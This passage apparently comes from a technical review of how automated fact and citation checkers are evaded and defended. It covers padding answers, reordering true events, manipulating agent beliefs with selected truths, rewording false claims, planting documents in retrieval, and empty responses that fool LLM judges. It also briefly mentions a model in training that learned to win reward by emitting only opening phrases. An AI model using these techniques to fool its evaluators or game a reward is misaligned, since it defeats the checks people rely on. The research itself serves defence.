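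Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took the claims that FActScore had accepted in ordinary biographies, used a language model to make about half of them false, and merged the results into new biographies. The originals scored 54.0% on average and the corrupted versions 47.7%. Adding six trivial sentences to the corrupted versions raised their average to 54.2%, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%, with all the false claims still in the text. With Core, the originals scored 49.6%, the corrupted versions 41.0%, and the corrupted versions with ten extra sentences 42.2%.

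### How Core chooses which claims count

Core sits between decomposition and the support judge, and passes on only some of the claims. It starts by running an entailment model on each claim and the sentence it came from, to catch claims that the decomposer invented. It then runs the model on every pair of claims. If one claim in a pair follows from the other, Core can keep only one of them. Each claim also gets a weight $w_i$ for how much it tells the reader, and an optimiser finds the permitted set with the greatest total weight:

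$$\max_x \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}, \qquad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 if not. A further constraint requires at least a chosen share of the kept claims to follow from their original sentences.

The weights depend on a list $H$ of "bleached" claims, which are statements that hold for almost anything in the subject area. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, the preprint of the same work, list the nine they used for biographies, including "X is a person" and "X breathes". A model estimates the probability of each claim $c$ given each bleached claim $h$, and the weight is

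$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\left[-\log P(c \mid h)\right].$$

A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and a claim with a probability of 0.01 gets about 4.6. Core then subtracts a small constant, which makes the weight of a trivial claim negative, so the optimiser leaves the claim out.

In the padded bridge answer, Core removes "It is a bridge" because it is trivial. "It crosses a river" follows from "It crosses the River Tamm", and the last two sentences only restate that claim, so Core keeps one of the four. If the models judge these claims correctly, four claims remain, the sources support three of them, and the score returns to 75%.

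The weighting also discourages a writer from listing alternatives in the hope that one is right. Suppose an answer states that the bridge opened in 1931 and in 1932, and the decomposer produces both the whole statement and its two halves. The halves would score one supported claim out of two. Core instead selects the whole statement, which is false, if it is less probable than the two halves taken together.

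Core has a larger gap because the weights affect only which claims it keeps, and the final score counts every kept claim equally. Sixteen separate true details from the engineering register, such as the number of rivets and the maker of the lamps, would still raise the bridge answer's score to 95%. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues also had a model discard irrelevant sentences, but these details are relevant because the question is about the bridge.

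The list of bleached claims creates another gap. For biographies, it includes "X is famous" and "X is a star", which are not true of everyone. If an answer calls an obscure clerk famous, Core will probably drop the claim as trivial before it reaches the judge. The list should include only statements that must be true of everyone the checker might cover. Core also has a second safeguard against trivial claims, but the formula printed for it in the preprint cancels the weight of informative claims instead. Anyone reimplementing Core should follow the written description of this safeguard.

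Core also lowered the scores of ordinary answers, from 83.4% to 71.3% on the medical questions. Jiang and colleagues compared how the scores changed but didn't collect human verdicts, so their results don't show whether the lower figure is more accurate.

All the padded text in these tests came from models that researchers had prompted or trained to pad. The best evidence on ordinary text comes from Wanner and colleagues, who, while developing DnDScore, applied Core to Min and colleagues' biographies from twelve models. With one method of splitting text into claims, Core cut the average number of claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, but the score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The largest fall for any method was 3.7 points. Ordinary biographies therefore produce many redundant claims, but these inflate the score very little, presumably because false claims are repeated about as often as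 true ones. Core also missed some repetition, keeping several claims that all amounted to "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

### How splitting changes the claims

Some of the redundancy comes from the checker itself. Wanner and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits the actor Liam Neeson's rise in the mid-1990s to his starring role in *Schindler's List*, directed by Steven Spielberg. Plain splitting produced six claims, one of which combined several of the others. Adding Neeson's name to the sentence before splitting it produced seven, including a new claim that recognition came after the film's release. DnD, a method that splits the sentence and adds context in one step, produced eight, including a claim that the mid-1990s were the years around 1995. The biography's writer never made that claim but could get credit for it.

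Splitting can also make the judge check a claim about the wrong person or thing. The judge accepted the claim "She wrote for the school's newspaper", taken from a biography of the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones, but rejected it once the text named her and Wesleyan University. In another biography, the judge accepted that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor, then rejected the claim when it named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*. Splitting can also remove dates. If "In 2010 the bridge still carried trams" becomes "The bridge carried trams", a 1935 timetable supports it.

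Wanner and colleagues measured the effect of added context by running the same judge on DnD's claims with and without it. The context changed about 19% of the verdicts. About 16% of all claims went from unsupported to supported, and in nearly half of those a name had replaced a pronoun. About 3% went from supported to unsupported. These are the claims that matter for evasion, because they had passed only while the judge lacked the context.

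DnDScore gives the judge the short claim to verify and the longer version to show what the short claim refers to. This keeps a true claim from being rejected because of an error in its context. For example, DnD wrongly gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the real name of a different wrestler. The judge rejected the longer version of "He began his wrestling career" because of the wrong name, but DnDScore accepted the short claim. With this method, the judge checks the wrong name only if it is listed as a separate claim.

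DnDScore moved 0.5% of claims from supported to unsupported, compared with the 3% that changed when the judge verified the longer version alone. Some of that difference is justified, as with the wrestler, but some may be false acceptances. Wanner and colleagues counted changed verdicts without checking them all against human ones, so DnDScore's higher scores don't prove that it is more accurate.

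The best claim size depends on the judge, so splitting text as finely as possible works well for some judges but not others. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, built claims containing one to sixteen facts, as well as fragments smaller than a fact, and measured different judges' confidence in their verdicts. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, an older Llama 7B model about claims with two, and a fine-tuned T5 model about claims with four.

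Lu and colleagues then trained a small model to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. They rewarded it for raising the judge's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities the judge gave to "true" and "false". On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence averaged 0.07 higher than with four existing ways of splitting. Accuracy on claims from Perplexity's search system averaged 0.12 higher.

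On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Lu and colleagues call the accuracy gain negligible, but their results show a fall for claims with four facts. With retrieved evidence, accuracy on those claims was 65.2%, compared with 80.9% to 88.7% for the existing methods. This comparison may overstate how well the existing methods work, because in one set-up all four scored exactly 83.5%, as they would if the judge had given every claim the same verdict. Even so, anyone who tuned a splitter on confidence alone would have seen only an improvement.

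### True statements in a misleading order

Splitting a text into separate claims also discards the order of events. Suppose the sources record that the council dismissed its bridge engineer, that a crack later opened in the deck, and that the mayor then resigned. An answer reads: "A crack opened in the deck. The council dismissed its bridge engineer. The mayor resigned." Readers will probably conclude that the council dismissed the engineer because of the crack, which opened after the dismissal. The sources support each sentence, so factual precision is 100%. The answer passes even if every claim must be supported, and Core doesn't change the score because the three claims are distinct and informative.

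*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts based on 1,303 summaries of television episodes and works of literature. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, instructed to treat each event as happening after the last. It avoided unnecessary linking phrases, which might have turned the false order into an explicit claim.

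Zheng and colleagues controlled the difficulty by setting the share of event pairs that were in the wrong order. The most heavily shuffled texts had 80% to 90% of pairs reversed and the most lightly shuffled had 5% to 15%, with two levels in between. Two people checked 200 of the texts and found that, at each level, at least 98% kept the events intact and at least 96% changed the overall meaning.

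The table shows how well the checkers distinguished the true summaries from the shuffled ones. The measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a true summary scores higher than a shuffled one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Checker | Heavily shuffled | Lightly shuffled | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Checks sentences or claims one by one* | | | |
| FActScore | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
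| SummaC-Conv | 56.5% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| *Compares whole texts* | | | |
| ROUGE word overlap, three versions | 53.9–54.6% | 54.1–54.6% | 54.0–54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.4% | 50.1% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3% | 54.9% | 57.9% |
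| Qwen3 8B | 64.4% | 54.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.2% | 58.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| *Checks facts and their order* | | | |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even with GPT-4o-mini as its judge. The same model scored almost 14 points higher when it read both texts whole. A better judge would not fix FActScore's result, because FActScore's design never shows the judge the order. Performance on whole-text reading depends much more on the model, and a stronger one than GPT-4o-mini might do considerably better.

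DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as the repair, separates events from descriptive facts, such as the length of a span. It checks every fact against the source. It then puts the correct events in the order the source gives and in the order the answer gives, and compares the two. The score is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

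The misleading bridge answer reverses one of its three pairs of events, so $S_{EO}$ is $2/3$. The answer contains only events, all of them correct, so its DoveScore is also $2/3$. The next table shows how the score changes in longer answers with the same fault.

| Answer | Factual precision | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|
| Three events in the true order | 100% | 100% |
| Three events, first two swapped | 100% | 66.7% |
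| The same, plus one supported descriptive fact | 100% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus nine supported descriptive facts | 100% | 91.7% |
| Ten events, two neighbours swapped | 100% | 97.8% |

DoveScore is still an average, so padding raises it. A single swap also lowers the score less in a longer story, even if it reverses who was to blame. A checker meant to block misleading answers would do better to flag each reversed pair and determine whether the reversal changes the meaning.

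Zheng and colleagues report that DoveScore beat AlignScore, the best of the methods that check sentences or claims one by one, by 8.6 percentage points. It beat GPT-4o-mini, which read whole texts, by only one point, and scored below both that model and Qwen3 32B on the most lightly shuffled texts. Its practical advantage is that it can show which facts or events are wrong. MontageLie does not measure how often ordinary summaries mislead through the order of events, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately rearranged the events in every deceptive text.

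### Conclusions that no source states

True statements can also mislead an agent that reads them as evidence, if it draws a conclusion that none of them establishes. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated social media feed. Their system, Generative Montage, uses several model agents to select true material about a news event and arrange it into posts that suggest a chosen rumour without stating it. A separate agent, acting as a neutral analyst, then reads the feed and decides whether the rumour is true. The material and the rumours came from Twitter posts about six real events.

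The analyst accepted the rumour in an average of 74.4% of cases with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight ones. Among the 14 models, acceptance ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. On one event, acceptance was 77.0% with the full system, 69.7% without the agent that arranges the posts, and 26.8% when a single agent did all the work. Choosing the material and revising it through several rounds therefore mattered more than order alone.

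In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used 1,090 rumours from the same six events to look more closely at how the mistakes arise. In one case, posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. The analyst concluded that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of the deaths. In another, the analyst mistook a count of 13 people for a count of hostages.

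Hu and colleagues tested a majority vote of five analysts and, separately, a judge model that reviewed the feed together with the analysts' reports. Neither reliably caught these errors, and acceptance stayed above 50% in both tests. A citation checker's support judge should reject an explicit claim such as "he was the first victim", but it will pass the claim if it fills the gap in the evidence as the analyst did.

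The rumours were false or unverified, so an agent that accepted one reached an unsupported conclusion but not necessarily a wrong one. Some of the material also came close to stating a rumour rather than suggesting it. In one printed example, the draft behind the posts mentions reports of a suspect's religious conversion, and the rumour is that he had converted. The feeds were built to deceive, so the acceptance rates don't measure how often an agent draws such conclusions from an ordinary feed.

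In the later study, Hu and colleagues also looked for signs that a feed had been manipulated. Removing the post that was most persuasive on its own weakened the analyst's belief more than removing a random one. But the same pattern appeared in artificial cases where the evidence did support the conclusion, so a post's influence on the verdict cannot show whether the verdict is justified.

Their proposed Grounded Monitor checks for support instead. A language model reads each post and separates what it directly establishes from what a reader would have to assume. A rule-based component then removes the assumptions and tests whether any support remains. If the feed promotes a claim that no single post directly supports, the monitor warns the agent. With these warnings, four models' accuracy in deciding which claims to accept rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The test included true claims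 as well as rumours, so the models could not have improved simply by rejecting everything.

The monitor distinguished rumours from true claims best when the claim was a single fact, such as a number or an identity. Claims that properly combine two sources are harder. If one page dates the bridge to 1931 and another dates its lamps to 1951, together they establish that the lamps came twenty years later, but neither does alone. A citation checker that used the monitor's rule would reject that claim. To avoid this, the checker could require the writer to state the step that joins the two pages, here a subtraction, and check that step separately.

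## Tests of the support judge: edits, rewording and empty answers

A support judge should give the same verdict when a claim's wording changes but its meaning and the evidence do not. Researchers test this by editing the text and checking whether the verdict changes. Many studies report a single failure rate that combines false acceptances and false rejections, although only false acceptances are evasions.

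Chen, Liu and Qiu ran adversarial tests on summary checkers in their 2021 AdvFact project, before prompted language models became common judges. Early work concentrated on which types of error a checker detected. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) examined whether a score changes more after a real correction than after an edit that corrects nothing.

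### Edits that correct nothing

Ramprasad and Wallace tested six metrics that score a summary against its source document. Five of them (QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) use smaller specialised models. The sixth, ChatGPT-DA, prompts GPT-4o-mini for a score.

They first trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. They counted a summary as easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, and as hard if it classified it wrongly with high confidence. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the rest. This suggests that the metrics rely on the same surface features. But the hard group includes both unsupported summaries that look supported and supported ones that look unsupported, so the drop reflects both kinds of error. The group probably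 also includes summaries that people labelled wrongly, since no classifier could predict those labels.

The next test used pairs of summaries, one containing an error and the other the same text with a minimal correction by a person. GPT-4 then produced further versions that changed the wording but were meant to keep the meaning. The table groups the main results by the error each would cause in a checker.

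| Change to the summary | Effect on the score | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random sentence from the source, leaving the error in place | Rises in every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, often as much as for a real correction | False acceptance |
| Add a phrase with no factual content | Rises by 0.1 to 0.15 in most of the specialised metrics | False acceptance |
| Express the same meaning through a negation | Falls, especially in MiniCheck and UniEval | False rejection |
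| Correct the error | No meaningful rise in QuestEval | False rejection |

The first row is padding again, this time against metrics that give a whole summary a single score. Requiring every claim to pass would stop it here too.

To find the score-raising phrases in the second row, Ramprasad and Wallace took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. They chose a fragment that mentions the document but ends before reporting anything from it, and a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document. On four of the metrics, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary often raised its score by more than switching from a small model to a much larger one did. ChatGPT-DA's scores barely changed.

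These are average changes in score, and the study does not report how many verdicts they would reverse. With a pass mark of 0.5, a rise of 0.15 would change the verdict only for summaries that started between 0.35 and 0.5. In one hand-picked example, an empty phrase raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49, still below that pass mark.

### Judges that already know the answer

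ChatGPT-DA resisted the edits, but a large language model also has knowledge from its training that can influence its verdicts. If an answer correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia but cites a page that names Sydney, a judge that relies on that knowledge may pass the citation. This is a false acceptance, even though the answer is true. The same judge may reject an answer that repeats the page's mistake, which is a false rejection if the checker is meant to test whether the page supports the answer.

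Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with altered versions, each with an article rewritten to match. When GPT-4o-mini judged summaries against the factual articles, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. It did so in 3.1% of cases when judging against the rewritten articles, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed.

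They conclude that GPT models often rely on what they learned in training instead of the article. The judge reversed the order of two summaries in about 3% of cases, which is less than "often" suggests, although a judge can misread an article without reversing the order. The risk should be greatest where the source differs most from what the model learned, as with recent news, revised statistics and fiction.

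### Rewording a false claim

Someone who wants a particular claim to pass can do more than make small edits. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), sorts published attacks by whether they change the claim, the evidence or both. It then sorts them by the component they target (the search for evidence or the verdict) and by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles. Of the 38 attacks on claims, 22 alter characters or words and 16 generate new sentences. Another 13 attacks tamper with the evidence.

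Many of these attacks cause false rejections. One method inserts trigger words that flip a model's prediction, and according to the survey it is particularly effective at turning "supported" into "refuted". Other attacks mostly disrupt the search for evidence. Rewriting claims in a conversational style cut one retriever's recall from 90% to 72.2% on FEVER, a large set of claims checked against Wikipedia. A checker that treats missing evidence as a failure will usually reject a claim if the search misses the right page, whether or not the claim is true.

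Most of the attacks in the survey predate fact-checkers that search the web with a large language model. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targets these newer systems by rewording claims. It groups the rewordings into three classes, shown here with invented versions of the repairs claim.

| Class | Methods | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the search | Rare synonyms, unusual names, extra background, scattered keywords | "At no time has remedial work shut the old road crossing over the Tamm" |
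| Disrupt the reasoning | True but irrelevant statements, complex syntax, conditional phrasing, double negation | "There has been no year in which repairs did not leave the bridge open" |
| Add steps | Indirect references, simple facts recast as chains of relations | "The crossing whose span the register gives as 214 metres has never closed for repairs" |

An automated loop chooses among them. One model rewrites the claim, and a stand-in fact-checker with web search returns a verdict and an explanation. Other components then compare the result with the original and check that the meaning has not changed. A planner decides whether to stop, refine the wording or switch to another method. The attacker has no access to the internals of the target systems and develops each rewrite entirely on the stand-in.

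Ou and colleagues used 1,642 real claims, split almost evenly between true and false. They submitted the rewrites to three other fact-checking systems. Simpler attacks, such as swapping characters or substituting lookalike letters, succeeded in 4.3% to 12.1% of cases on these systems. DECEIVE-AFC succeeded more often, but any wrong verdict counts as a success, including a true claim judged false. For two of the systems, the precision, recall and number of claims in each class are enough to calculate separately how often true claims were judged false and false claims were judged true, assuming "positive" claims are the true ones.

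| System | Success rate | Accuracy | False claims judged true | True claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in with web search | 36.6% | 90.5% → 57.4% | 4% → 25% | 15% → 60% |
| HiSS | 19.5% | 77.5% → 61.9% | 17% → 36% | 29% → 40% |
| LEMMA | 18.8% | 66.1% → 51.1% | — | — |
| DEFAME | 31.4% | 78.7% → 53.7% | — | — |

Only about a third of the extra errors on the stand-in system were false acceptances, compared with nearly two-thirds on HiSS. Judged by the headline success rate, the stand-in would appear far more vulnerable than HiSS, but the share of false claims that passed rose by about 20 percentage points in both. The pre-attack figures for LEMMA and DEFAME are not consistent enough for the same calculation.

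These systems run a new web search for each wording, so the evidence could change with the wording. A rewrite may have succeeded because the search returned worse pages, even if the judge made no error. Citation checkers that open the pages an answer cites don't run a search, so the first class of rewording, which scatters keywords to mislead the search, should do little against them. The other two classes still apply.

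Ou and colleagues propose two defences but do not test them. One is to train the fact-checking model on pairs of original and reworded claims. The other is to check the system's intermediate steps, such as the search queries it writes and the quality of the pages it finds. It would be simpler to have a separate model restate each claim plainly before the search begins. The system would then have to compare the restatement with the original, because omitting a word such as "never" would create a new error.

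### When the rewrite makes a different claim

A rewrite evades the verdict on a claim only if it still makes that claim. If "It has never closed for repairs", said of a bridge, becomes "It has stayed open during some repairs", and the records confirm this, the judge is right to accept it. Ou and colleagues guard against such changes in meaning, but their final test is fairly loose. It requires only that the rewrite not contradict the original, with people reviewing cases that fail the stricter tests. The weaker sentence about the bridge does not contradict the stronger one, so whether it is rejected depends on the reviewers.

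Their results show how much a validity check matters. Without the component that monitors meaning during rewriting, the stand-in's verdict flipped slightly more often, in 43.3% of cases instead of 42.1%. But the share of cases where the verdict flipped and the rewrite passed the final check fell from 36.6% to 23.1%, so nearly half of the flips came from invalid rewrites.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, built a stricter test around this problem. AtomEval breaks the original claim and its rewrite into "atoms", each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities and negations. It then checks that every atom in the original can still be recovered from the rewrite. An entailment model decides whether the rewrite implies the atom, and explicit rules compare details such as dates and numbers. For an original claim $C$ with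 atoms $A(C)$ and a rewrite $C'$, the test is

$$H(C,C') = \prod_{a \in A(C)} \text{Pres}(a,C'),$$

where $\text{Pres}$ is 1 if the rewrite preserves the atom and 0 if not. Losing one atom therefore makes the whole rewrite invalid. The valid success rate over $N$ claims counts only rewrites that change the verdict and pass the test:

$$\text{valid success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{the verdict changes}]\; H(C_i,C'_i).$$

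The rewrite may add material if it keeps the original claim. For example, "The bridge, a favourite with anglers, has never closed for repairs" passes, but "The bridge has rarely closed for repairs" fails because it drops "never".

Cen and colleagues took 400 false claims from FEVER and kept the evidence fixed. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim in five ways, with one attempt at each and no feedback from the judge. The judges were versions of Gemma-7B and the older, smaller BERT, both trained on FEVER. Each table cell gives the raw success rate, then the valid success rate. Because the original claims were all false, a valid success means the judge no longer gives a false claim the correct verdict of "refuted", as evasion requires.

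| Kind of rewrite | Written by | Gemma-7B as judge | BERT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial or reworded | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% → 2.4% | 12.7% → 10.3% |
| | Mistral-7B | 40.5% → 4.8% | 25.7% → 9.7% |
| Complex, with several statements | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% → 7.5% | 57.1% → 51.7% |
| | Mistral-7B | 68.3% → 8.8% | 90.0% → 15.1% |
| Mixed with other facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.5% → 8.3% | 31.1% → 13.3% |
| | Mistral-7B | 37.1% → 4.3% | 58.6% → 14.2% |
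| Details omitted | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% → 2.1% | 25.1% → 1.5% |
| | Mistral-7B | 78.4% → 0.3% | 49.9% → 0.0% |
| Unsupported details added | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% → 2.9% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 39.0% → 12.7% |

Omission does worst, as one would expect, because the omitted detail is often what made the claim false. Against Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B had an average raw success rate of 53% over the five kinds of rewrite, compared with 17% for GPT-4.1. Their valid success rates were almost equal, at about 5% each, so Mistral-7B's apparent advantage came from rewrites that had changed the claim.

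Even after the correction, GPT-4.1's complex rewrites succeeded against BERT 51.7% of the time. BERT is an old model, and the same rewrites succeeded only 7.5% of the time against Gemma-7B, so the choice of judge makes a large difference. An attacker with feedback and more attempts should succeed more often.

Sentence similarity measures do not solve the validity problem, because a sentence with one year changed still looks very similar to the original. GPT-4.1's omission rewrites succeeded against Gemma-7B 41.1% of the time. A common similarity threshold kept nearly all of these successes (40.3% of the rewrites), although only 2.1% were valid.

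AtomEval's test also makes mistakes. Two expert annotators checked 400 rewrites, and the reported precision and recall imply that the test passed about 40 that the annotators considered invalid and failed about 10 they considered valid. The valid success rates may therefore still be somewhat too high.

In another respect, the valid success rates may be too low for a developer's purposes. One false claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, when the evidence gives 2007. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the correct year but added that insiders believed the film was shot in 2005, and the judge no longer refuted it. AtomEval rightly excludes this as an attack on the original claim, because the rewrite no longer gives 2010. But the evidence does not support 2005, so a checker that passed the new sentence would have made a false acceptance. Raw success counts such cases together with harmless corrections,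 and valid success excludes both. A developer also needs to know how many of the accepted rewrites lack support, whether or not they keep the original claim.

To test whether invalid attacks could be made valid, Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repair 40 of them using AtomEval's diagnoses. All 40 repaired attacks preserved the original claim, but only nine still evaded the judge. Preserving a false claim while evading the judge is evidently much harder than doing either alone.

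### Answers that avoid the question

An answer can also pass by claiming almost nothing. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied "soft failures", in which a system replies fluently but avoids giving a useful answer. They caused these failures by planting one document per question in the collection the system searches. The attacker changed only the evidence, and the model wrote the answer. Each document was designed to rank highly in the search and contained claims that records conflict or that the matter is disputed, which tends to make a cautious model hedge.

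One example question is where the film *The Great Outdoors* is set. The system normally answers Bass Lake, California. After the attack, it mentions Bass Lake but also suggests two other lakes, cites an invented standards body on the conflict between records, and advises consulting several sources.

Adding a citation check removed few of these answers. The table shows the share of questions in each of three sets that still produced a soft failure.

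| Defence | General questions | Financial questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| Citation check | 85.5% | 93.4% | 81.6% |
| Self-RAG, which critiques its own retrieval and answers | 66.7% | 68.1% | 60.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 61.6% | 77.3% | 57.1% |

It is debatable whether the citation check failed. If a planted document reports that the records conflict, it supports the sentence "The records conflict", so the judge is right to accept that sentence and the mistake is trusting the document. But the answer also names other lakes, and the extract that Zhang and colleagues print from the planted document mentions none of them. A claim-by-claim check should require a source for each one, but a checker that exempts hedged claims would miss them.

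Self-RAG's figures are lower partly because it switched from hedging to refusing to answer. On financial questions, refusals rose from zero to 24.2%. Refusals leave the reader no better informed than hedged answers do, but they are easy to recognise.

The attack was weaker on some newer models, such as Qwen3-4B, where it caused soft failures on 52.9% of the general questions. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini both to guide the attack and to score the results, but human raters' totals differed from the model's by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

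A checker could address the problem by requiring any answer that reports a conflict between sources to cite at least two independent sources that do conflict. The judge would read each one. A separate test of whether the answer addresses the question would catch other evasive replies, much as ALCE's fluency measure catches a copied passage.

### Empty answers

The most extreme test gives the judge a response with nothing in it to assess. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many language models mark such responses as correct. They noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce little except short opening phrases and its judge kept rewarding them.

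Zhao and colleagues gave the judge a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and the judge replied yes or no on whether the response matched the reference. They submitted ten responses that contained no answer, so every "yes" was a false acceptance. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, and stock phrases that introduce a solution, some in other languages. The questions came from three mathematics sets and two general ones.

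The table shows the average rate over all responses and question sets, and the highest rate for any one combination of the two. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human judges on ordinary answers, corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
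| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | — |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | — |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5 7B, retrained) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 7B (the same, with empty answers added) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Zhao and colleagues write that punctuation alone could fool GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. In their results, however, a blank space produced the 35.9% rate. The highest rate for a punctuation mark was 24.4%, for a colon.

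The last column is the most worrying for anyone choosing a judge. Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. A test set of real answers contains few empty ones, so it is unlikely to reveal this fault.

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these openings as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and retrained Qwen2.5 7B. The ten test responses were not among the new examples, but the retrained judge, Master-RM 7B, still rejected almost all of them. Its agreement with people stayed high, so it does not seem to have done this by rejecting good answers too. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since training on those alone had already cut the average acceptance rate for the test responses from 12.6% to 1.1%.

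Two other remedies gave mixed results. Having the judge reason step by step and vote over five attempts lowered the average for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7B version from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better on mathematics than on general questions. The 72B model's average fell from 87.6% to zero on one set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general sets. For general questions, the judge often needs to see the question to make sense of the answer.

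Applying these rates to a citation checker's judge is an inference, because that judge compares a claim with a passage, not a response with a short reference answer. A working claim filter should also discard blanks and punctuation before they reach the judge. The evidence closest to the citation task is more reassuring about prompted models. When Ramprasad and Wallace used GPT-4o-mini to compare summaries with documents, empty phrases barely changed its scores. They used different phrases and a different prompt from Zhao and colleagues, so the results do not conflict. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current models could be quite different.

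Although an accepted blank does not mislead a reader by itself, a judge that accepts one has not compared it with anything, and it may treat a vague but harmful sentence in the same way. A developer can easily test for this by sending the judge empty claims with real evidence, and real claims with empty or unrelated evidence. The second test is more useful for citations, because a judge that accepts the repairs claim alongside a blank page will probably accept it with any citation.

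### Testing whether support is stable

The tests above edit the text to find a judge's weaknesses. A checker can also edit it as a defence, on the principle that real support should survive changes that do not affect meaning. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer.

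Their method finds the most relevant passage for each item and scores the match in three ways. The first checks for the same words, allowing for some variant spellings. The second compares meaning, using numerical representations of both texts. The third compares numbers by dividing how many appear in both the item and the passage by how many appear in either. If the answer gives the span as 214 metres and the passage contains both 214 and 1931, the number score is 1/2. If the answer gives 241, the score is zero, even if the sentences are otherwise similar. The method combines the three scores with weights that depend on the type of item, and a separate rule subtracts a penalty for obvious contradictions.

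It then repeats the scoring after each of four changes:

- removing the strongest piece of evidence
- standardising punctuation and capital letters
- compressing spaces
- deleting everything except letters and digits

The lowest of the four scores shows how fragile the match is. Ordinary normalisation can create false matches, as when Vaquill's conversion turns "10²" into "102". Because this method keeps the lowest score, a false match created by one change cannot raise the result.

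For an item with combined support $m$ (after any penalty) and lowest support $s$, the risk score is

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(-m)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Working through three simple cases, without contradictions, shows how much fragility counts.

| Item | Support | Lowest support | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, and the match is stable | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
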